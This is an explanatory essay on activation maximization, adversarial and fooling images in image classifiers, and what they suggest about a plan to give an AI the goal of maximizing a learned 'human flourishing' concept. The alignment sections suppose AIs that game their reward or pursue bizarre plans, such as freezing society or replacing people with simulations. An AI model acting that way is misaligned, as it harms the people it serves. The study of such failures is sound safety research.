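# When maximizing a feature does not produce its concept: the evidence from activation maximization

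## What activation maximization is and what is inferred from it

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A researcher picks a part, such as the output that scores how much a photograph looks like a bell pepper, and has a computer search for the input that activates it most strongly. Most of this work is on networks that process images, so the result is usually a picture. For the bell pepper output, the picture often looks more like television static or scattered scraps of shiny green skin than a bell pepper.

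The method has its roots in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while they recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular position and angle. Neuroscientists call the images that make a cell fire its preferred stimuli. They later found cells in the visual pathway that responded to much more specific images, including some that fired for a single celebrity such as Halle Berry. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) start from these experiments in their survey of the methods for artificial networks, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, and credit Erhan, Bengio and others with turning the idea into an optimization problem.

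Writers on AI safety have used the resulting pictures as evidence about one way future designers might try to give an AI a goal. The designers would find the part of the AI that represents something good, then make the AI value anything that activates that part. If the input that most activates the bell pepper output contains no bell pepper, the plan that most activates the "good" part might contain nothing good.

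### Units, directions and readouts

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers made of neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer below into one number, its activation. Networks for images repeat the same neuron at every position in the picture, and all the copies together form a channel. A *unit* is either a single neuron or a whole channel, with the channel's output reduced to one number, usually by averaging over positions. A training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, until the network gives good answers. Nobody assigns a unit its meaning, so researchers have to work it out afterwards from the inputs that make the unit respond.

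A meaningful feature can be a combination of neurons. If a layer has 500 neurons, their activations are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.3 times another, which a researcher can treat as a single feature. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an illustrated article in the online journal Distill, adds a neuron for "black and white" to a neuron for "mosaic" and shows that maximizing the combined direction produces pictures of black-and-white mosaics. It is less clear whether single neurons are especially meaningful. One research group found random directions just as meaningful as single neurons, while another found single neurons interpretable more often. The article leans slightly toward the second finding, but concedes that researchers have almost no idea how to select the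 directions that matter.

A *readout* is the number a unit or direction produces, when someone treats that number as a measure of how strongly a concept is present. The number is a fact about the network, but the claim that it measures dogs or peppers is a hypothesis that someone formed by looking at a limited set of inputs.

One concept can have several candidate readouts, and their maxima differ. An image classifier (a network that sorts pictures into categories) produces a raw score $a_i$ for each category $i$, then converts the scores into probabilities as $e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$. A search can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of the other categories, without making the image any more doglike. According to *Feature Visualization*, maximizing raw scores gives better-looking pictures, though this might only mean that probabilities are harder to optimize. But Nguyen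 and colleagues point out that an image built to maximize the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike, and that another category sometimes ends up scoring higher than the target.

### How the search works

Write $a(x)$ for the readout that the network produces on input $x$. Activation maximization looks for

$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$,

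which means the input, out of all possible inputs, with the highest readout. Nobody can try them all. CaffeNet, the image classifier that Nguyen and colleagues use for most of their illustrations, takes pictures of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, which makes over 150,000 numbers to choose. Calculus gives a shortcut. The gradient $\partial a/\partial x$ holds, for every one of those numbers, how fast the readout would rise if that number went up slightly. So the computer starts from a random image, calculates the gradient, moves every pixel a little way in the direction that helps, and repeats:

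$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \partial a/\partial x$

The step size $\eta$ comes from trial and error, and the loop ends when the readout passes some threshold or after a set number of steps. The calculation is nearly the same as the one used to train a network, except that it changes the image instead of the weights.

The procedure climbs whatever hill it happens to start on, and the landscape has many hills. What papers call "the maximum" is therefore the highest point that a particular search reached. There might be a higher one elsewhere, with a different appearance. (In practice searches from different random starts often end in similar pictures, which is some comfort.)

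The formula also does nothing to restrict the search to natural images. Suppose the readout is just a weighted sum of the pixels, $a(x) = w \cdot x$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so each step adds $\eta w$ to the image, and after $t$ steps the image is $x_0 + t\eta w$. The starting image $x_0$ soon becomes negligible, leaving a picture of the weights that grows more intense with every step. A penalty on intense pixels, $-\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, stops the growth at $w/2\lambda$, which is the same picture at a fixed intensity. Real networks are far from linear, but the search still adds anything that raises the activation, whether or not it could appear in a photograph. Without further constraints, it usually ends in noise-like images that people cannot recognize but that classifiers still assign to the target class.

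Researchers who want a legible picture therefore add a *prior*, which is a constraint, penalty or image-generating model that keeps the search near natural inputs. In the simplest form, they maximize $a(x) - R(x)$, where $R$ grows as the image gets less natural, for instance when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Activation maximization used to picture what a unit responds to is called *feature visualization*. The terms overlap in the literature, and some papers also use "activation maximization" for a simpler method that involves no synthesis.

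That plainer method is to run a large collection of real images through the network, sort them by readout, and look at the top few, often nine. These are *dataset examples*. Nguyen and colleagues list several problems with relying on them. The researcher has to test every unit on a huge collection, which may still lack the most informative images. A photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't reveal whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Even a large set of high-scoring images doesn't describe what the unit does, especially as the top nine may all illustrate only one of several things it responds to. Synthesis can help distinguish the bird from the branch, because the search only adds what raises the readout. It also needs no access to the training images.

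Dataset examples show the whole range of a unit's behaviour, including inputs that activate it moderately, whereas a search produces a single extreme. The two methods can also correct each other. In one case in *Feature Visualization*, a picture synthesized for a neuron seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the search had to produce several different pictures, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron actually responded to fur. Photographs from the dataset confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

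Dataset examples look natural because they are real photographs. So when the photographs that most activate a unit all show peppers, but the image synthesized to maximize its activation looks like static, the difference needs explaining.

### A plan that depends on a concept at its extremes

Alignment is the problem of building an AI with the motivations its designers intended. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI systems with learning algorithms like the brain's, published a plan for what he called mediocre alignment. He had no strong reason to think the plan would succeed or fail, but he considered it better than the alternatives he knew.

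The AI Byrnes has in mind learns a model of the world and uses it to think up plans. A separate component, the value function, scores each thought, and the AI pursues thoughts that score well. Byrnes proposes to let such a system learn from human language until it has the concept "human flourishing", which it needs to understand people who use the phrase. The engineers then find the pattern of neural activity that goes with the concept, perhaps by noting which neurons are active when a character in a video speaks the words. They edit the value function to give this pattern an extremely high value, and possibly set the value of everything else to zero. From then on, the AI judges its plans by how well they activate the concept. In the vocabulary above, the pattern corresponds to a direction, its activation is a readout, and planning becomes a search for thoughts with a high readout.

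He compares this to a person whose greatest hero declares that the moon is wonderful. The person becomes a fan of the moon, collects moon memorabilia, and would fight a supervillain who wanted to blow it up. An AI that felt this way about human flourishing might work hard to keep it in the universe.

Byrnes raises several objections himself. The neurons the engineers pick might represent "person saying the words 'human flourishing' in a video", so he wants extra checks on what the pattern means before anyone edits anything. He is less worried that the AI would trick itself into believing that flourishing was everywhere. It would have to plan the trick first, and it would score that plan by its present values, under which self-deception does nothing for human flourishing. This reply seems right to me, but it doesn't address a harder case, in which the AI deceives nobody and some bizarre plan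 activates the concept more strongly than any good one.

Byrnes admits that he does not know what would happen in that case. The researcher Stuart Armstrong named this difficulty *concept extrapolation*. Episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), an interview with Armstrong, explains it as extending a concept sensibly to situations where things are different, as physicists had to do with "mass" after special relativity, or as people do when they decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Byrnes thinks "human flourishing" inside an AI is a loose bundle of learned associations that ordinary situations activate together. An unprecedented plan might strongly activate half of the bundle and contradict the rest, and the AI would then somehow settle what it cared about without the designers' input. In the longer series of posts from which he condensed the plan, he imagines an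 AI that stops society from ever changing because change would spoil the match with its concept, and one that replaces real people with an endless computer game of simulated ones. He adds that things might also turn out well.

Byrnes later became more pessimistic about the plan. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of the year's work, he writes that it has "severe issues" that may not be solvable at all. His main objection is that it fits badly with an AI that keeps learning, with changing circumstances and with concept extrapolation. It also unnerves him that no agent with such a motivation system has ever existed, but he still has no better idea. One apparent remedy is to freeze the AI's desires at a good moment, and in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) he considers limiting how those desires update. He finds that this helps against an AI that games its reward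 but brings back the problem of concept extrapolation, and he offers no elegant way out. He also doesn't expect engineers to manage by inspecting the concept as it shifts. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he warns that they would have to keep pausing the AI to re-read its changing model of the world, while a more careless firm ran its own AI at full speed.

Byrnes reaches these worries by thinking about what concepts are, without relying on strange pictures from image classifiers. Activation maximization can add examples of real networks whose readouts people have driven to extremes.

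### The inference from pictures to AI goals

The argument that connects the two runs as follows.

1. On ordinary inputs, the readout tracks the concept.
2. Strong optimization of the readout finds inputs far from ordinary ones.
3. On those inputs the readout is high and the concept is absent.
4. So an AI under pressure to raise the readout would abandon the concept.

An invented example shows how the first three can all be true. Suppose a readout adds one point for each unit of pepper in an image and a tenth of a point for each unit of a certain green texture. In photographs, both quantities range from 0 to 10. Pepper then contributes up to 10 points and texture at most 1, so the readout is a good pepper detector. If a search raises the texture to 1,000, covering the frame and leaving no room for a pepper, the readout is 100, about nine times the highest score a photograph could get.

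When a readout counts irrelevant things, the concept disappears at the maximum only if those things crowd it out. If texture and pepper did not compete for space, the highest-scoring image would contain plenty of pepper along with an extreme amount of texture. For an AI that can rearrange the whole world, the corresponding question is whether the other things its readout counts would use up the resources that people need.

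A milder version of the argument relies on what the blogger Scott Alexander calls the tails coming apart, which Byrnes links to his problem: two quantities that agree over the ordinary range usually diverge at the extremes, so the input with the highest readout is not the one with the most of the concept. This is much easier to believe than the claim that the concept is absent. It also supports a much weaker conclusion, because an AI that produced a second-rate version of human flourishing would be a disappointment, while one that produced none would be a catastrophe. Deciding between the two claims requires a judge of the concept other than the readout, which in the image experiments means people looking at the pictures. Even human judgement has not settled everything, and alignment writers have disagreed about the most face-like possible image.

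The inference also moves from one kind of search to another. A gradient search over pixels can set each of 150,000 numbers freely. An AI of Byrnes's type chooses among plans that its own model of the world can generate, which may keep it closer to sensible possibilities, as a prior does with images. But a very capable AI's plans would involve technologies and societies that have never existed, so they could be completely unlike anything in its training (*off-distribution*). Activation maximization also keeps the network's weights fixed, so it is decent evidence about a frozen readout but poor evidence about one that keeps learning while the AI acts.

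### Four rival explanations of a strange maximum

When maximizing a pepper feature produces an image that isn't a pepper, the network's concept of a pepper may have broken down under optimization, but other things could produce the same image. These explanations have different consequences for the argument.

The readout may respond to things other than the concept. A classifier only has to distinguish peppers from the other categories in its training set, and shiny green skin may be enough for that, without the shape of a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for images that show several scattered pepper segments instead of one pepper. This explanation supports the alignment argument most, because skin and peppers appear together in photographs, so the readout would look faultless until somebody optimized an image to maximize it.

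Alternatively, the unit may never have stood for that concept alone. *Feature Visualization* shows a *polysemantic* neuron, one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Its maximum may look like a botched cat, but the mistake is in labelling it a cat neuron. The argument then fails at its first premise, because the readout did not track the concept on ordinary inputs either. Looking at a wide range of dataset examples, including those that activate the unit only moderately, should reveal this. The mixed neuron doesn't show whether a direction that isolates cats would have a good cat at its maximum.

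The search method may add artefacts. Many image networks shrink the image as it passes through their layers, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, and these operations leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A search that follows the gradient copies the patterns into the image. Researchers can check for this by changing how the search takes its steps while leaving the readout alone. If the new search reaches an equally high readout with a recognizable pepper, the static was one of several high points and the old method was biased towards it. The static still scores high, so an AI could in principle find its equivalent, depending on how the AI searches.

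The last explanation is that the search was allowed to leave natural inputs. A network isn't trained on static, so nothing in training pushes down its response to it. Tightening the prior tests this explanation, but a strong enough prior produces good pictures of peppers by itself, which makes it unclear how much of the picture came from the network. If this explanation is right, the question for the alignment argument becomes what, if anything, would keep an AI's own search among possibilities where its concept still works.

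These explanations can apply together, and a single picture is rarely enough to tell them apart. For the scattered pepper segments, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned only local parts. They also suggest that the fault may lie in adjusting images pixel by pixel, since adding another patch of green skin is easier than arranging the whole frame into one pepper.

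## Image classifiers searched without constraints

The searches that produced the scattered pepper segments discouraged unnatural images. Earlier searches had fewer restrictions, and between 2009 and 2014 researchers learned from them that a network that classifies photographs well can also classify with near-certainty an image that depicts nothing.

### The first searches

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) described the earliest version, which was tested on small networks that had learned, without labels, to model handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. The researchers picked a unit in the second or third layer, started from random pixels and followed the gradient to increase the unit's activation. Their one restriction was to rescale the image after every step so that its length (the square root of the sum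 of its squared pixel values) matched the average for real examples.

The researchers ran nine searches per unit from different random starts and were surprised that most ended in roughly the same picture. Some units in the digit networks produced shapes resembling digits, and some in the other networks produced gratings or corners. Each picture mostly activated the unit it was made for, but the pictures looked more like parts of images than whole ones. With patches 20 pixels on a side, the searches no longer ended in similar pictures, and the researchers doubted that units in networks for larger images would have such simple descriptions.

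In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied activation maximization to a full-sized classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They maximized a category's raw score, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. Each resulting image mixed several aspects of the category's appearance.

They also calculated the gradient at real photographs to see which pixels would change the score most. Those pixels tended to lie on the object. The network was trained without object locations, yet this method reached a 46.4% error rate in a localization contest, against 29.9% for the winner. So the gradient does carry information about the object, at least at a photograph.

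### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used dataset examples to find that random directions were as meaningful as single units. They noted that such examples explain a network's behaviour only on natural images, then examined inputs very close to those images.

Szegedy et al. (2013) took an image $x$ that the network classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network classify $x + r$ as $l$. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. They got AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, to label many different images "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. They called the altered images *adversarial examples*.

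Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. Digits with added noise of standard deviation 1 were hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

The changes also caused errors in other networks. The team trained one network on half of a digit dataset and another on the other half, then tested the second on changes designed for the first. Its error rate was 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. With the changes enlarged to a size of 0.1, the error rate was 43%, against 2.7% for noise. This suggests that the weaknesses come partly from the data and the training method, and aren't specific to a single network. The team guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" scattered everywhere among the inputs, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals, but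 said they didn't know how common the pockets were.

An adversarial example can raise an "ostrich" readout from low to high without adding anything ostrich-like to the image, although it does not maximize the readout. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues connects this with activation maximization, noting that a search started from a photograph instead of random pixels easily ends in an adversarial example.

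### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had hoped to produce recognizable pictures. They tested two networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits with an error rate under 1%, and a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

Their main search method was an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for each category. In each round, it copies one of these images, changes the copy at random and runs it through the network. If the copy scores higher than the current best image for any category, it replaces that image. The method needs only the network's outputs, not gradients.

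The search used two image encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel starts as random noise and mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, so one mutation can change the whole image, and the images tend to have symmetry and repetition. People had already used the indirect encoding on the website Picbreeder to breed recognizable objects by choosing the images they liked, and the ImageNet classifier often labelled those objects as people did. So the encoding could produce recognizable images if selection favoured them.

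For each digit, evolution with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to find static that the digit network classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence. The method was less effective on the ImageNet network, where the median confidence after 20,000 generations was only 21.6%, although 45 categories had an image at 99% or more. With the indirect encoding, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations, slightly above the network's median of 86.7% on photographs it classified correctly.

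The indirectly encoded images were meaningless to people who hadn't seen the label, but once told it, they could often see features of the labeled object. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated a motif. Deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little, which suggests that the network added up local features regardless of whether their arrangement made sense.

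They also used gradient ascent, starting from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise, to raise the classifier's probability for a category to 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Adding a penalty on intense pixels, like the one Simonyan used, made the images more recognizable and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6%.

These searches show that images without the concept can score as well as good photographs, but not that they score best. A probability cannot exceed 100%, and the gradient searches stopped just short of it, so a photograph of a starfish might still reach a higher raw score than any of the fooling images. An AI that only needed a high readout might stop at a fooling image, but one maximizing its readout would have to keep searching.

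Nguyen and colleagues attributed the result to how classifiers learn. A classifier learns the probability of each label given an image, so it only has to draw boundaries between categories. The region it labels as starfish can be far larger than the region that real starfish photographs occupy, and it gives confident answers for images deep inside that region, far from every boundary. A model that also learned how probable each image was could lower its confidence on improbable ones. The researchers couldn't test this on ImageNet because such models did not yet work well on large photographs.

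Using several networks at once was only a partial defence. The researchers averaged the confidence of three classifiers with different designs and evolved images to maximize that average. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 categories still had an image with at least 90% confidence.

### Retraining on the fooling images

Adding fooling images to the training set did not prevent evolutionary search from finding new ones. Nguyen and colleagues collected images that had fooled the digit network, put them in an eleventh category, and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. The new network classified real digits as well as the first, but evolutionary search found new images that fooled it with 99.99% confidence. They repeated the cycle until they had 15 networks, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence was 73% for one network,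 76% for another, and above 97% for all the others.

Retraining did, by contrast, make the ImageNet classifier harder to fool. Adding a category of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary category, lowered the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Without the extra weight, retraining didn't prevent fooling. When shown 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, which uses the same encoding, the retrained network put 45 of them in the fooling category. It had apparently learned to spot the style of the encoding, which is much easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. That protects against an opponent who keeps using the same style, but probably not against one who can switch.

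In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a digit network until it made no errors on images of pure noise. Moving one of these images a single step along the gradient could fool the network again.

### Later networks

Image networks have changed a great deal since 2014 but still have this weakness. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) report that unrestricted pixel searches still typically end in unnatural, high-frequency patterns. They also built adversarial examples for two more recent classifiers, one of them a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. The altered images made the networks classify a ladybug as a monarch butterfly and a pineapple as a ladybug. The transformer required changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, compared with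 0.01 for the other network. The demonstration used only three pictures, so the results are little evidence of how often the attack works.

Fooling images have also become easier to make. *SPOOF* (2025) replaces evolution with a simple hill climber, which makes small changes to an image and keeps those that raise the classifier's confidence. It consistently finds images that classifiers label with high confidence even though almost every pixel is blank.

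*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests the opposite case, altering photographs to destroy their content while keeping the readout high. At the largest alteration, ResNet-152, a mid-2010s classifier design, still labelled every image correctly. The experimenters used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to estimate how many images were still recognizable. CLIP recognized 33% of the altered images, compared with 61% when the experimenters added random noise of equal strength instead. On a set of very small pictures, the order reversed at moderate strength, and CLIP recognized 66% of the altered images and 17% of the noisy ones. CLIP is only a stand-in for human judges, and an imperfect one if it has weaknesses of its own. According to *Robustness Tokens* (2025), adversarial attacks on an open version of CLIP sharply lower some of its largest internal activations,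 so internal readouts can be attacked as well as final answers.

### Why many small pushes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues, who included the lead author of the 2013 paper, proposed a much duller cause than pockets. Consider a readout that is a weighted sum of pixels, $w \cdot x$, and change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The readout rises by

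$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$,

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. The change to any single pixel stays tiny however large the image is, but the effect on the readout grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Most neural networks consist largely of weighted sums, because these are easier to train, so the team argued that networks inherit the problem.

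Their evidence was that crude methods work. One such step, with the signs of the gradient in place of the signs of the weights, made a digit network misclassify 89.4% of its test images with an average confidence of 97.6%, though people could still read the digits. When the team kept moving in the same direction, the scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer stayed the same over a long stretch. If the errors lay in small pockets, the wrong answer would not have lasted that long.

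"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that fooling images can be made without a search. Given 10,000 images of random noise, a digit network assigned some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, and a purely linear classifier did so for 59.8%. The paper concludes that evolutionary search was more than was needed, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the elaborate patterns in the evolved fooling images came from the search's image encoding.

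Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a model that learns how probable images are, a kind of model that Nguyen and colleagues had hoped would resist fooling. It misclassified 97.5% of adversarial digits. Another model of this kind might do better, but learning how probable images are is not enough by itself to prevent fooling.

### A worked example

An invented readout shows what this does to the maximum. It has one input $c$ that measures the concept, with weight 1, and 10,000 nuisance inputs $n_i$ that have nothing to do with the concept, each with weight 0.01:

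$a = c + 0.01\,(n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_{10{,}000})$

Suppose that on natural data the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each input then adds its squared weight to the variance of the readout. The concept adds 1, and the nuisance inputs together add $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$, so the concept accounts for half the variance. The standard deviation of the readout is $\sqrt 2$, about 1.4.

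This detector is mediocre, but its highest-scoring natural examples would still be strong instances of the concept. Among a million natural inputs, the highest readout would be about 6.9. Half of that would typically come from the concept, whose input would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average.

Suppose every input moves by 0.05 in the direction that raises the readout. The concept contributes 0.05 and the nuisance inputs together contribute 5, so the readout rises by more than three standard deviations. If the signs of the changes were random, the readout would typically move by 0.07. This is why Szegedy's team could ruin a network's accuracy with small, chosen changes, even though random noise of the same size was harmless.

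To find a maximum, we have to decide which inputs are allowed. If each one may range over ±3, the best choice is to set them all to 3:

$a = 3 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 3 = 303$

Nuisance inputs contribute 99% of this total. The concept is still present, with its input at 3, the highest value allowed, but 10,000 nuisance inputs are also at their limits. An image of this maximum might show a good pepper obscured by static.

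A gradient search that starts from zero reaches the maximum readout of 303 in two stages. In the first, the concept input rises 100 times as fast as each nuisance input because its weight is 100 times as large. When it reaches its limit of 3, each nuisance input is only at 0.03 and the readout is 6, half of it from the concept. That is close to the best score in a million natural inputs. In the second stage, only the nuisance inputs rise, and they take the readout from 6 to 303. The share of the readout that comes from nuisance therefore depends on how long the search continues.

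Suppose instead that we hold the total length of the input at its natural value, $\sqrt{10{,}001}$ or about 100, and let the individual inputs take any value. The best input then points in the same direction as the weights. The length of the weight vector is $\sqrt{1 + 1} = \sqrt 2$, so the maximum is

$a = 100 \times \sqrt 2 \approx 141$

Half of this comes from the concept, whose input is now $100/\sqrt 2 \approx 71$, while each nuisance input is an ordinary 0.71. This maximum does contain the concept, but at about 71 standard deviations, far beyond any natural input. Checking how probable the input is would not catch this. With independent normal inputs, the probability density depends only on the length of the input vector, and this one is as long as a typical natural input.

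Combining the two limits makes the maximum worse. If we hold the length at 100 and also cap every input at ±3, the concept stops at 3 and the rest of the length goes to the nuisance inputs. The maximum is about 103, and 97% of it is nuisance. If we instead limit the sum of the inputs' absolute values, the maximum puts all of that sum on the concept, because each unit there raises the feature 100 times as much as a unit anywhere else.

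The weights are the same in all these cases, so the permitted set of inputs determines where the maximum lies and how much of the concept it contains. Past results fit this fairly well. Erhan fixed the length of the image and Simonyan penalized that length, and their pictures contained recognizable parts. The fooling-image searches that limited only the range of each pixel usually produced static. Constraints that favour natural-looking images narrow the permitted set further. For Byrnes's AI, the permitted set would be the plans it can think up, and nobody knows whether that set resembles one defined by a range for each input, a fixed length or a budget.

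### Where real networks differ

The nuisance inputs in the example are unrelated to the concept, but real readouts often rely on things that accompany it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "building", in an image classifier. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as input and yields a direction for the concept. They collected images that lacked the concept but that the probe wrongly flagged as containing it, and trained a second probe to detect those images. None of the second probe's training images contained the concept, yet it detected the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing.

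The two probes also found similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical), compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Much of an ordinary probe's weight therefore seems to reflect the concept's surroundings. Each probe learned from only 100 images, so better ones are possible, and the researchers found that some other probe designs tracked the concept more closely. But engineers would be using much the same procedure if they looked for "human flourishing" by noting which neurons are active when people discuss it.

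A real image network also has no single input for the concept. It computes any information about peppers from pixels through many layers, where one feature can cancel or amplify another, so the weights in the formula are only local. Simonyan and colleagues treat the score as linear near one image and recalculate the gradient elsewhere. Goodfellow and colleagues saw straight lines in a small digit network, and they claimed that linearity explains a large part of their findings, but not all of them. A network with many layers can in principle keep its output steady around every training image and still tell the categories apart, which a linear network can't. Training that makes networks less sensitive to irrelevant changes in the input would change where the maximum lies.

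Unlike a linear readout, which has one best direction, a real network has many, and different runs of evolution found different-looking images for the same category. Static that fools a network can also be hard to find. After 20,000 generations of mutating pixels, evolution still had not found static that the ImageNet network classified with high confidence for most categories. Part of the difficulty may be that an image must score low on the 999 other categories, including close relatives, to get a high probability for one. Dog and cat categories, which are numerous in ImageNet, were especially hard to fake.

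Some readouts aren't even roughly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response to a category is strongest at a learned central point and fades with distance in every direction. It never gave any digit a probability above one half on the 10,000 noise images. It still misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on normal digits. Searching such a readout for its maximum should lead back to something like the examples it learned from. However, the network generalized poorly, and when the team tried deeper versions, every model that resisted the attacks failed to fit its training data well. A readout like this would also give a low score to anything good that didn't resemble its examples.

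## Feature visualization with constraints

Researchers learn little about what a unit detects from an image that activates it strongly but looks like static. Since about 2015, feature visualization researchers have mostly dealt with this by changing the search rather than the network. Some constraints change which image is the maximum, while others change only the path the search takes. The newest methods no longer look for a maximum. The images have become much clearer, but it has also become harder to say what a clear image proves about the readout.

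### Where the fine patterns come from

Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. The fine waves, called high frequencies, make neighbouring pixels differ. Photographs consist mostly of broad waves, with some fine ones at the edges of objects. An unconstrained search, however, soon fills the image with fine waves.

*Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to the shrinking layers, which leave checkerboards in the gradient. If such a layer slides a three-pixel window along a row two pixels at a time, the first window covers pixels 1 to 3, the second 3 to 5 and the third 5 to 7, so pixel 3 belongs to two windows and pixel 4 to only one. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every window it belongs to, so if the weights are all alike, pixel 3 gets twice the gradient of pixel 4. In two dimensions some pixels get four times as much as others, in a checkerboard.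 Pooling layers that keep only the largest value in each block have a similar effect, because the pixel with that value gets the whole gradient and the others get none. In a deep network, several such patterns overlap.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, found some support for this in an image generator. Units in its early layers gave clear pictures even with a naive search, and they credit the short path the gradient has to travel. (Early units also detect simpler things, which may be enough to explain it.)

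Layers that shrink the image can't be the whole cause of the high-frequency patterns. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to make a picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the pictures had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, even though VGG shrinks the image repeatedly through pooling and a standard vision transformer shrinks it only once, when it cuts the image into patches.

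### Penalties, random shifts and Fourier steps

The most direct remedy is to penalize high-frequency patterns. The search can subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, called total variation, or blur the image slightly after every step, which in effect penalizes higher frequencies more. Both methods remove noise but also soften real edges. A bilateral filter, which blurs without smearing edges, does a little better.

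Another method is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before every step, so that the search maximizes the average readout over all these versions. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A pepper is still recognizable after it moves by one pixel, but a checkerboard's light and dark squares swap places, so it tends to lose in one position the readout it gained in the other.

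Penalties and random shifts both change the quantity the search maximizes, so they change the maximum. An AI choosing among plans might face a constraint similar to random shifts without anyone imposing it. Plans rarely work out exactly, so a plan that scores well only if every detail goes right would have a low expected score, provided the AI allows for its own errors when it scores plans.

Changing the coordinates of the search is different. Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts the strength $z_f$ of each wave, and a fixed factor $s_f$ converts that strength into the image, so that $x_f = s_f z_f$. If $g_f$ is the gradient for the wave in the image, the gradient for $z_f$ is $s_f g_f$. A step in $z_f$ therefore changes the image by

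$\eta \, s_f^2 \, g_f$.

With $s_f = 1/f$, a wave with ten times the frequency changes a hundredth as much. *Feature Visualization* also decorrelates the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs, and reports that the images look much better and form faster.

The new coordinates leave the readout and its peaks unchanged, though they may change which peak the search reaches first. The article leaves open whether they only speed up the search or steer it somewhere else. The readout keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that the search is still climbing slowly. But the new coordinates still seem to reduce the fine patterns when every other constraint is removed. A clear picture from this method alone would be decent evidence that the readout has a high point that looks like the concept, but most of the pictures in the article also used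 random shifts.

### A generator as prior

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a much stronger constraint. They took a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into an image, and searched over codes instead of pixels:

$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left( a(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \right)$

Here $G(y)$ is the image the generator produces from code $y$, and $a$ is the readout under study. The search can only find images the generator can produce. It also kept each number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, which substantially improved the images.

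The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a layer inside CaffeNet. Its output had to match the original photograph's pixels and features, and to fool a second network that tried to tell it from real photographs. The resulting pictures were the most realistic that activation maximization had produced. Many showed a whole object, such as a single centred table lamp, which the researchers took as evidence against the older idea that classifiers learn only local colours and textures. Generators that worked from a late layer, which summarizes the entire image, produced coherent objects, while those that worked from earlier layers typically produced repeated fragments.

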